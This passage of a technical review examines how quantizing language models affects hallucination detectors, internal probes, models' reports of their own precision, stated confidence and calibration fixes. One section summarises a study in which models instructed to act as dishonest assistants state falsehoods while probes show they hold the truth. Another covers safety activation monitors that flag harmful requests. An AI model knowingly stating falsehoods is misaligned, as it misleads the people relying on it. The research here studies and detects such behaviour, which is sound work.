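The paper reports that quantization slightly reduced AUROC and left the ranking of the detectors largely the same. It also reports that ordinary semantic entropy lost more AUROC at lower precision than the paper's own detector, especially on TriviaQA and SQuAD. The paper plots AUROC but gives no values for 16, 8 or 4 bits, so a developer can't tell from the text whether "slightly" means 0.01 or 0.05.

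The summary results also don't show whether detectors become less accurate when models are quantized, because they give win rates, the share of tests in which one detector beat another. A detector could win every test at both 16 and 4 bits while its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60, as long as the others fell too. The win rates also cover different models at different precisions. For sentence-length answers, Vipulanandan and colleagues tested three Llama models at 16, 8 and 4 bits but two Mistral models only at 8 and 4 bits, so only the Llama models can be compared with their 16-bit originals.

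The Llama-3-8B figures in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* are therefore more useful for judging how compression affects free-text answers, despite their wide margins of error.

### True and false statements inside quantized models

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, did test quantized models against their originals. They studied truthfulness in three ways:

- For logical reasoning, models judged simple statements as true or false, along with negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or".
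- For common sense, they judged 4,450 claims, many of them ambiguous or disputed.
- For falsehoods that people commonly repeat, they answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

The next table shows the accuracy of two chat models on the true-or-false tests.

| Model | Version | Simple | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 bits | 97% | 93% | 95% | 56% | 77% |
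| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits, AWQ | 95% | 92% | 90% | 55% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits, GPTQ | 97% | 93% | 95% | 59% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 bits | 96% | 93% | 92% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 bits, AWQ | 94% | 90% | 74% | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 bits, GPTQ | 96% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that 4-bit quantization has little effect on most of these tasks. This holds for most models they tested, but the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B lost 18 points on "and" statements and 8 on common sense, while the GPTQ copy lost almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, the 4-bit copies did slightly worse than the originals. Llama-3.1-8B picked the best answer 38.6% of the time at 16 bits, 36.5% with AWQ and 36.3% with GPTQ.

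The researchers then added an instruction before each true-or-false statement. Some told the model it was an honest assistant or a neutral judge, and others that it was a dishonest assistant that always lies. They tried six wordings of each. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with the honest and neutral wordings, but the deceptive ones often made the models give false answers.

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal values of each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ copy, using statements on five topics, and tested them on a sixth. In the upper layers, the probes separated true statements from false ones with close to 100% accuracy, whether the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. The researchers refer to this result when they write that quantized models "know" the truth while stating a falsehood.

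This test is the best evidence here that such information survives 4-bit quantization, because it used new topics and the original model and its quantized copy gave similar results. But the statements were simple, such as which country a city is in. When both models score close to 100%, the test can't reveal a moderate loss on harder questions.

The deceptive instructions also worked on the 16-bit models, so the results don't show that quantization makes models easier to push into lying, although the paper's title and conclusion could suggest it. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. A model instructed to lie has the correct information and gives the opposite answer. A clinic is more likely to encounter a model that never learned the fact, and a probe can't recover information the model doesn't have.

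### Using a 16-bit model's probe on a 4-bit copy

Fu and colleagues trained a new classifier for each copy. A developer who already has a probe for the 16-bit model would prefer to reuse it, since training a new one may require hundreds of graded answers.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them unchanged on quantized copies. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

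The probes worked almost as well on the quantized copies. The median drop in AUROC was 0.002 for bitsandbytes at 8 bits and NF4, and 0.006 for GPTQ and AWQ. Across all 840 tests, which included an 8-bit method that also quantizes activations, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 16 and never fell below 0.70.

These results make it plausible that a truthfulness probe would transfer too, but they don't establish it. The 840 tests come from just two models, and many of the probes were trained on overlapping samples of the same data. The threshold set on the 16-bit model could still be wrong for the quantized copy. These probes also run on the user's prompt, which is the same for the original and the copy, while a truthfulness probe runs on the model's answer, which may differ between them.

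*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) shows why a change in the answer matters. The study used probes that classified film reviews and spam messages. It changed only the number format, between 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, and how many inputs the processor handled at once. It did not quantize the weights to 4 bits.

Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, where both runs had the same text. During generation, about 0.1% changed when the two runs had produced the same tokens, but 12.9% changed when the tokens differed. Khatri also found that comparing overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

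Quantizing to 4 bits changes the text far more often. If it changes 5% of token choices, and these changes are independent, a 20-token answer stays the same only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The probe will therefore often judge a different answer on the 4-bit copy. Some of its changed verdicts will be correct, because a false answer has replaced a true one. A developer can separate the effect on the probe from the effect on the text by first running both models on the same fixed answers, then grading the answers that the 4-bit copy writes itself.

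An old probe is much more at risk from fine-tuning than from quantization. Duan also tested QLoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of an NF4 model. The median loss was 0.057, and the loss was at least 0.05 in 54% of the tests. A clinic that downloads a 4-bit model already adapted to medicine therefore can't rely on results from models that were only quantized.

### What each detector costs on a small device

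The detectors differ most in how many extra answers the model has to generate. The table uses the sample counts from the studies above.

| Detector | Extra answers | Second model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token margin | None | No | Token probabilities |
| Hidden-state probe | None | No | Internal values, graded answers for training |
| Attention entropy | None | No | Attention values |
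| Lexical overlap | 5 | No | None |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 5 | Yes, for 5 comparisons | None |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | Yes, for up to 20 comparisons | None |
| EigenScore | 10 | No | Internal values |
| Vipulanandan and colleagues' detector | 10 | Yes | Token probabilities |

With five samples, semantic entropy can need 20 comparisons, because the second model has to check each of the ten pairs in both directions. The added calculation in Vipulanandan and colleagues' detector takes only 6 to 10 milliseconds per question on a workstation graphics card, after about a minute of setup. This doesn't include the time to generate and compare the ten answers, which is far longer.

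Without a graphics card, the extra answers are hard to justify. Kurt's server generated about 5 tokens a second with a 4-bit Llama of 8 billion weights, so a 60-token answer would take 12 seconds and five more would take another minute. The developers of llama.cpp measured 72 tokens a second for a similar file, and at that speed the five extra answers would take about 4 seconds. Repeated sampling, like averaging over option orders, can use up the time that quantization saved.

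For Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe needs only 4,096 multiplications per answer, while the model performs billions for every token. Training the probe takes more work. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 labelled answers, and the clinic would need a clinician to grade a similar number from its own 4-bit copy. Aiersilan ran the whole study on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and the sampling methods took most of the four to eight hours of running time.

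The clinic's developers should probably start with token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, and add a probe only if it does better on their own graded answers. Attention entropy also takes almost no extra computation, but it worked well only when the model had a reference passage. It could suit an assistant that answers from patient records, though someone would have to test it on answers the model itself writes.

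Semantic entropy probes offer some of the benefit of sampling without the delay. Kossen and colleagues published the method in 2024, and *ShED-HD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations on small devices, describes it. Developers sample many answers to each question in advance, compute the semantic entropy, and train a probe to predict from a single answer whether the entropy is high. Nobody has to grade the answers, and the laptop doesn't have to generate extra ones. The developers could do the sampling on a faster machine, as long as they run the same 4-bit file there. The probe would still miss any false answer that the model gives consistently.

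## What compressed models say about their own reliability

Asking the model is simpler than building a detector. The clinic's staff could ask the assistant whether quantization has damaged it, or how sure it is of a particular answer. These questions need separate tests, because a model that can't report its bit width might still state lower confidence in doubtful answers.

### Can a model report its own precision?

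The most thorough test comes from Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. (Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which people don't recognise their own impairment.) They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the 16-bit Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, using GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest. They asked the originals and the copies whether they had any internal modification, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 forms, which varied in wording and option order, and each version answered every form three times.

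A model that always answers "quantized" will be right about every 4-bit copy and wrong about every 16-bit original. Izawa and colleagues therefore compared each copy's answers with its original's.

The 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the error margins across quantization methods approached 20 points. The researchers attribute the shifts to severe loss of performance rather than awareness. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-8B, whose 4-bit copies lost only 1.3 points on average on MMLU-Pro. A stronger preference for one answer letter might explain the change better. Because the researchers balanced the order of the options, such a preference would pull the share of "quantized" answers toward 50%, which would be an increase if the original rarely gave that answer.

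In another version of the test, each model first saw one of its own answers to a benchmark question. This didn't consistently help.

Poon and Xu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*. They report that many models can accurately detect their own compression, especially when the prompt includes reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that these examples gave away the labels and that the study had no chance-level baseline. If so, the models may have taken the answer from the prompt, and the newer study is better evidence because it compares every compressed copy with an original.

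### Rounding leaves a trace inside the model but little in its text

A model's internal values contain information about its precision. Izawa and colleagues ran the same 3,000 questions through the 16-bit version of each model and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies. They then trained linear classifiers to tell the three apart from the internal values at the last token of the prompt. On the embeddings, which stay at 16 bits, the classifiers scored 33%, or chance. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed there through the middle layers. It fell in the final third of the layers but remained above 80%.

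This result is less remarkable than it sounds because chat prompts usually end with the same formatting marker, so the first layer's rounding errors probably add almost the same offset each time. A classifier with thousands of labelled examples can easily learn that offset. Accuracy was about 70% to 90% when the researchers averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, which differ between questions.

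The models' written answers contain much less information. The researchers fed answers from all three versions into the 16-bit model and trained classifiers on the resulting internal values to identify which version wrote each answer. Accuracy stayed just below 40%. For Gemma, the classifier recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers, 37% of the 16-bit ones and 30% of the 8-bit ones.

Izawa and colleagues also fine-tuned the 16-bit models on 42,000 examples to recognise the precision of the model that wrote a text. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models.

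| Task | Chance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind one text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% |
| Choose which of two texts came from a given precision | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% |
| Choose which of three texts came from a given precision | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% |

Training helped mainly when the model could compare texts. Given one answer from each precision, the trained models picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. The clinic's laptop runs only one copy of the model, which would have to judge a single text without others to compare, and training made little difference on that task.

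### Training a model to read the trace

Since the trace exists internally, Izawa and colleagues tried to teach the models to report it. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and shared it between the 16-bit model and its two GPTQ copies. All three versions received identical prompts asking for their bit width, so they could get the right answer only from their internal values. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%, even on wordings held back from training. As a control, they trained an adapter on three identical 16-bit copies, and accuracy stayed at chance.

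The adapter failed on other quantization methods. With AWQ and round-to-nearest, 8-bit copies always answered "16-bit". Just changing GPTQ's group size from 128 weights to 64 or 256 caused a sharp drop in performance, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem. The adapter had learned to recognise particular files rather than quantization in general.

The training also had side effects. When the researchers asked the trained models whether they were modified or quantized, the 16-bit versions answered yes more often too. Replies to ordinary questions became too short, and benchmark scores fell slightly.

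All these experiments used models of 8 to 32 billion weights with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better.

### What a correct report would be worth

The clinic's developers can already read the bit width from the file. They need to know how much the rounding damaged the model, and bit width predicts that poorly. On MMLU-Pro, the 16-bit Qwen3-32B scored 69.1%. Its 4-bit GPTQ copy lost 1.3 points and its 4-bit round-to-nearest copy lost 43.3, yet both would be correct to answer "4 bits" if asked their bit width. Gemma-3-27B lost 18.8 points with 8-bit AWQ but only 2.8 with 4-bit GPTQ.

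The question about internal modifications is closer to what the developers need, and the models couldn't answer that reliably either. A system therefore can't rely on a model's own answer to tell whether quantization has degraded it. Someone has to compare the quantized copy with the original on the same questions, as Khan and T did when they found that an 8-bit copy changed 5% of a small model's answers.

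None of this shows that a model's confidence in individual answers is unreliable. A model can assign similar probabilities to two competing answers without information about its own weights, and this can produce low confidence at any numerical precision.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured a Llama model's confidence on factual questions from PopQA that it answered correctly before 4-bit GPTQ compression and wrongly afterwards. After the confidence scores were rescaled using labelled examples, the median for these new errors was 0.50 for the most obscure facts and 0.60 for the best-known ones. A threshold of 0.75 would withhold at least half of these errors, along with some correct answers. According to the paper, such figures don't show that a model recognises its own loss of knowledge. An abstention rule can work without that recognition if enough wrong answers fall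 below the threshold.

### Stated confidence before and after quantization

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) has the clearest comparison of stated confidence before and after quantization. It tested Qwen2-VL, a model family that answers questions about images, using the 2-billion-weight model at 16 bits and in 4-bit NF4, and the 7-billion-weight model in NF4. Only the two 2-billion-weight versions isolate the effect of quantization, because the study didn't test the larger model at 16 bits.

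Each version had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Each photograph appeared in its original state and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths, for a total of 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per version. The prompt specified two lines, one with the answer and one with a confidence from 0 to 100. Ferdous compared the stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

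| Measure | 2 billion weights, 16 bits | 2 billion weights, 4 bits | 7 billion weights, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies that included a confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than 2 points. The AUROC of its token probabilities fell by 0.15, while that of its stated confidence rose by 0.05. The rise isn't evidence of an improvement, because the AUROC for stated confidence covers only replies that include a confidence number, and after quantization more than a third of replies had none. The scores before and after therefore describe different sets of answers. Stated confidence was also barely better than guessing before quantization. A program that abstained whenever the number was missing could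 answer at most 64% of the questions.

The missing numbers may also explain part of the fall in the token-probability AUROC. When a reply contained only the name of the dish, Ferdous averaged the probabilities over the whole reply instead of the part after "Answer:". Suppose the 4-bit copy almost always answers beignets, but has a 55% chance of starting with the name and a 45% chance of starting with "Answer:". The name can have a probability close to 1 when it follows "Answer:", but when it comes first, its first token has a probability of only 0.55, which lowers the average for a correct answer because of its format. Comparing only the replies that followed the format would show how much of the drop this explains.

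The sample is also small. The 4-bit copy averaged about 11 errors per 100 photographs, and all 19 conditions used the same 100 photographs. The fall of 0.15 is large enough to worry about, but its exact size is uncertain, and it comes from one small model on one task.

The study also gives a real example of good calibration with poor ranking. At 16 bits, the smaller model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, much better than the 0.053 for its token probabilities. The error was low because the model stated a confidence close to 0.9 for nearly every answer and was right about 90% of the time.

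For a 16 GB graphics card, Ferdous recommends the larger 4-bit model with a threshold on its token probabilities. This model had the best accuracy and ranking of the three versions. Ferdous set a threshold on the undamaged photographs and reused it on the damaged ones. Under the worst glare, the larger model answered 44% of the questions and made no errors, while the smaller 4-bit model answered 65% and got 18% of those wrong. Ferdous concludes that only the larger model's threshold can be trusted. That conclusion is too strong, because no errors in 44 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.6%. The comparison also leaves out the 16-bit version, so it doesn't show whether quantization made the smaller model's threshold less safe.

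### The evidence from text-only models

Few text-only studies compare stated confidence before and after quantization. In the broadest relevant study, Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, including quantized versions, and listed quantization among the factors that influence uncertainty estimates. They measured stated confidence both as a number and from hedges such as "probably" and "might", which a second model rated. Across the models, hedges gave better calibration and ranking than numbers or token probabilities.

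The clinic's laptop couldn't easily use this method, because the second model, Llama 4 Maverick, has about 400 billion weights. The hedging scores can also be misleading. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model rated those replies as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the small models' AUROC rose partly because badly formatted replies tended to be wrong. If quantization makes a copy follow instructions less often, its hedging score could seem to improve for the same reason.

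A quantized model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models in the 5-bit Q5_K_M format and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never went below 50 in more than 500 answers, although each got roughly a quarter or more of the questions wrong. The clinic's threshold of 0.75 would have accepted almost every answer in the study.

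The seven AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Answers with lower confidence were more often wrong, but they were so rare that flagging them would catch few errors. A new threshold can't fix this because the confidence scores were nearly constant.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal confidence classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt asked the models to classify "the answer above" without any explanation, so they probably named a class and never answered the question. Changing the numerical scale may not help much either. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models' ratings still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100.

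Cacioli didn't test the models at 16 bits, so the study can't show whether quantization caused these results. It cites Cacioli's earlier comparison of 5 and 16 bits as evidence that the format makes little difference to AUROC. But that comparison used token probabilities from one model, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the confidence numbers that models state.

### Overconfidence in commercial models

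Large commercial models are a useful baseline, because an overconfident 4-bit model may have been just as overconfident before quantization. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then rated its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100.

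| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Average ECE also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance adds a few hundredths to an ECE, so some of these differences may be smaller than they look.

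A model with 75% confidence and 85% accuracy is underconfident, yet it has an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply that at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

The study doesn't give the precision at which the companies ran their models, so its results aren't a strict full-precision reference. It also doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show whether the models' stated confidence would help a program choose which answers to withhold. It does show that researchers can't attribute overconfidence to 4-bit compression without also testing the original model.

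### Training 4-bit models to predict their own accuracy

Training can produce a much better confidence score than simply asking the model how confident it is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. All ten ran at 4 bits, with no 16-bit comparison, so the study shows that training can help quantized models but doesn't measure how quantization affected them.

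Before any training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to estimate its accuracy on a question without answering it. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the probability that the model gave to the right option. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter and a linear probe to predict that probability. On topics kept out of the training data, the correlation averaged 0.73. Some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of generated text, because the researchers added the adapter and the probe together.

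The trained score followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less familiar ones it followed the consistency of the model's answers, meaning how strongly the probabilities favored one option. For Qwen3.5-9B, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.99 on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones. On new medical topics, its correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

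Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when the model has learned something false. Yax and colleagues define it as 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the three other options 0.01 each, H is 0.17 and consistency is 0.88. The researchers saw this pattern on the medical questions, where the trained score was far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option.

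The method is also awkward to run on a small device. The model can't answer questions while the adapter is on, so the program has to switch it off to get an answer and on again to get the confidence. The medical version needed about 100,000 training questions. On unfamiliar topics, a clinic with a multiple-choice system could get much the same information without training by computing consistency directly from the token probabilities.

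## Methods for restoring uncertainty estimates

Developers can try to keep or repair the model's existing confidence score instead of training a new one. They can change the text the quantizer learns from before quantization, adjust the quantized model afterwards, or restrict when and how the model answers while the system runs.

### Choosing the quantizer's sample text

GPTQ's sample text usually comes from Wikipedia or the web and may contain few of the close decisions that rounding is most likely to change. If 1% of the texts in a large pool contain such a decision, a random sample of 128 texts has a 28% chance of including none of them.

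Yang and colleagues therefore pick the sample deliberately. Their recipe, Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), works as follows:

1. Collect 512 school science questions and 512 questions from SQuAD2, a test in which the model has to decide whether a passage contains the answer.
2. Run the 16-bit model on all of them and give each a doubt score of 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its two highest option probabilities.
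3. Fill a chosen share r of the sample with the most doubtful questions, each followed by the model's top option or options. Keep answerable and unanswerable SQuAD2 questions in balance.
4. Fill the rest with Wikipedia text or random questions.
5. Run GPTQ on this sample without any other change.

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt score of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. With 128 texts and r = 0.75, the sample has 96 doubtful questions and 32 ordinary texts. A question can be difficult for a model and still have a low doubt score. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the score is only 0.02.

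The best share r of close decisions in the sample depends on how people will use the model. Suppose close decisions make up a share θ of the questions in actual use, and a loss between 0 and 1 measures how far the copy departs from the original on each question. Yang and colleagues prove that the average loss in use differs from the average loss on the sample by at most the total variation distance between the two mixtures. If close decisions and ordinary text don't overlap, this distance is |θ − r|. For θ = 0.75, the bound is zero when r = 0.75 and 0.5 when r = 0.25.

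This is a limit on how misleading the sample can be, but it doesn't show how well GPTQ will do on the sample itself, so Yang and colleagues treat it as a guide to design rather than a formula for the best r.

### Results on eight models and nine benchmarks

The models had 0.5 to 8 billion weights and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On SQuAD2, the aim was to preserve the reference's decisions about which questions have an answer. GPTQ with Wikipedia text matched 74.5% of these decisions, and DPQ with r = 0.75 matched 85.0%. But GPTQ with randomly chosen questions matched 82.7%, so most of the gain came from using questions rather than from picking doubtful ones.

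Llama-3.2-1B also heavily skews these averages. Without it, agreement for DPQ, the best recipe, rises to 93.6%, which implies that the Llama-3.2-1B copy agreed with its original on only about 24% of decisions. For the other seven models, the eight leading recipes performed about equally well, with agreement between 91% and 94%.

On six broader multiple-choice tests, the r = 0.75 recipe did worse than milder ones, which is consistent with the mixture argument. It gave the same answer as the reference on 81.8% of questions, compared with 83.2% for r = 0.5 and 83.6% for random questions in the format of the task. NF4, which uses no sample text, agreed on 86.4%. A developer who mainly wants a faithful copy for multiple-choice questions should probably try NF4 before building a special sample.

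Neither recipe improved calibration much. The table shows how often each 4-bit method was worse than the reference across the 72 combinations of model and benchmark.

| 4-bit method | Lower accuracy | Higher ECE | Higher Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 84.7% | 66.7% | 81.9% |
| GPTQ, random questions | 83.3% | 61.1% | 86.1% |
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | 76.4% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| GPTQ, web text | 83.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% |
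| DPQ, r = 0.75 | 80.6% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| DPQ, r = 0.5 | 79.2% | 58.3% | 80.6% |

The better DPQ recipe only ties with plain Wikipedia text on ECE. A variant that selected questions by entropy alone did worse than anything in the table, at 73.6%. With 72 combinations, such a share typically varies by about 6 points by chance, so the column doesn't show that any recipe is better than another. It also doesn't measure the size of the changes. DPQ reduced the average shift in confidence from 0.058 with Wikipedia text to 0.032 or 0.036, but the shift with NF4 was only 0.019.

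The benefit didn't carry over reliably to AWQ. On SQuAD2, AWQ copies made with the r = 0.75 sample agreed with the reference slightly more often than those made with Wikipedia text, but their ECE was higher (0.250 compared with 0.212). AWQ uses the sample only to measure the average size of the activations, which may be why the choice of questions matters less.

Even if DPQ worked perfectly, it would only reproduce the original model's behaviour. On the six broader tests, the 16-bit models were right 72% of the time with an average confidence of about 80%, and a perfect copy would be just as overconfident. The method suits a clinic that has tested the 16-bit model and found its confidence reliable. It requires the 16-bit weights and a machine that can quantize them, so someone who downloads only a finished 4-bit file can't use it.

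### Temperature scaling

Anyone with a finished quantized model and some graded answers can use temperature scaling. According to *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), it is still the most widely used way to correct a trained model's confidence. Developers divide all the model's scores by a single temperature T, usually the one that gives the right answers in the graded set the highest overall probability. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence.

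Suppose the clinic's 4-bit copy answers yes-or-no questions, and is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 and 66% of those it gives with a confidence of 0.80. With two options, these confidences correspond to margins of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Dividing the margins by T = 2.12 reduces them to 1.39 and 0.65, and the confidences become 0.80 and 0.66, which match the accuracy of each group. Both groups used to pass the clinic's threshold of 0.75, but the less certain group now falls below it and is withheld.

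The clinic could have withheld the same answers by leaving the scores unchanged and raising the threshold to 0.91. For a two-option system that only shows or withholds answers, temperature scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. Temperature scaling is more useful when a person reads the confidence score or another program combines that score with other probabilities.

If rounding changes which option scores highest, temperature scaling can't change it back. It divides every score by the same positive number, which never changes their order, as *SupportCal* (2026) also notes. In the earlier margin example, rounding changed the scores of two options from 2.0 and 1.7 to 1.90 and 1.95. Halving the new scores gives 0.95 and 0.975, so the second option still leads.

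Temperature scaling can't improve how answers to two-option questions are ranked by confidence. Confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the margin between the two options' logits and T is the temperature, so for any fixed T it rises with m. If a wrong answer has a margin of 3 and a right one has a margin of 2, the wrong one has the higher confidence at every temperature. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same.

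With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order of questions ranked by confidence. Suppose the model gives the options probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 on one question, and 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on another. It is more confident on the first question, but at T = 2 its confidence falls to 0.42 on the first and 0.47 on the second. Such changes may help or hurt, and developers cannot correct a particular mistake using a single temperature for all questions.

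*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case of temperature scaling from outside quantization. A model's stated confidence on MedQA was so inflated that the best temperature was about 47.9. Scaling compressed its confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1 into about 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order. A system that answered only above 0.75 would therefore have stopped answering altogether. A new threshold could have let it answer again, but a threshold on the unscaled confidences could have selected the same questions.

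Within these limits, the method works well on quantized models. Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each combination of model and benchmark. On the six broader tests, the NF4 copies' average ECE went from 0.015 above the reference's to 0.050 below it. The DPQ copies' average ended 0.056 below the reference's, so the choice of sample text hardly mattered once each copy had its own temperature. The comparison favors the copies because the reference was left unscaled and because Yang and colleagues appear to have fitted each temperature on the same answers they scored. The second bias is probably small, since fitting one number to hundreds of answers can't cause much overfitting.

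A single temperature works only if the same correction suits every level of confidence. If the clinic's copy had been right on 80% of its answers at both 0.80 and 0.95 confidence, no single value of T would have made both confidence levels accurate. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling* instead varies T according to where an answer's confidence ranks among all the others.

More flexible corrections adjust each option's score separately, so they can also change the model's answers. On the six broader tests, one of them raised the quantized models' accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered their agreement with the reference from 82.5% to 77.7%. This could suit someone who needs correct answers but cause problems for a clinic whose staff have already approved the reference's answers.

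### Training a soft prompt

Zhong and colleagues go further and train the quantized model without changing its weights. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, with 4-bit copies from bitsandbytes and GPTQ. The models wrote out the chosen option instead of giving its letter. To measure confidence, the researchers either asked the model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or showed it several candidate answers and asked it to state a confidence.

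Calibration error was higher after quantization in 41 of 48 measurements. The median increase was about 3.4%. The increase never exceeded 3% for Mistral but reached 48% for Llama.

Half of those measurements use the upper bound calibration error, which Zhong and colleagues introduce. It is the average distance between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This is a poor measure of calibration. A model that is right on 80% of its answers and always reports 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If it always reported 1.00, its score would improve to 0.20. The Brier score doesn't improve with overconfidence in this way, and it rose in 21 of the other 24 measurements.

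To restore the uncertainty estimates, the researchers put 256 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every prompt. The model processes these vectors like words, but they don't correspond to any text. Each training example contained a question, the right answer, a model's answer and a mark for whether that answer was correct. The researchers used up to 4,000 examples from each dataset. Training adjusted the vectors to make the desired text more probable.

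Soft prompts lowered the error in 38 of 48 measurements, including 19 of the 24 Brier scores. Mistral's Brier scores fell by 26% to 44%. Qwen's fell by 40% to 53% for stated confidence. For confidence based on "yes" and "no", however, the changes in Qwen's Brier scores ranged from a 15% fall to a 5% rise, and the researchers' own score rose by 40% to 53%.

The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. On Mistral's GPTQ copy, the Brier score for "yes" and "no" was 0.181 with the soft prompt and 0.249 with temperature scaling. Reporting 0.5 for every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the scaled confidences were probably all close to 0.5, which makes them a weak baseline. For stated confidence in the bitsandbytes copy, temperature scaling did better (0.251 compared with 0.286), although Zhong and colleagues write that their method won on every measure.

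The soft prompts were trained on the same two datasets used to measure calibration, so it is unknown whether the improvement holds on new datasets. The only test on new material measured the accuracy of one Llama copy on MMLU, not whether its confidence became more or less reliable. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.9%, which is a tolerable loss.

Soft prompts also change the model's answers. One raised the bitsandbytes copy of Mistral from 55.5% to 71.7% on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that it helped the model do the test as well as judge its answers. A clinic that trained a soft prompt on its own questions might see a similar benefit, but it would have to review the model's answers again.

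### Restricting the model to a few answers

Some methods act while the system runs. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference*, Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2026) restrict the model to one token from a short list, such as the possible ratings or categories, and then apply temperature scaling to the scores of those tokens. They don't use sampling, so the same input always gives the same confidence, and small changes caused by quantization become visible.

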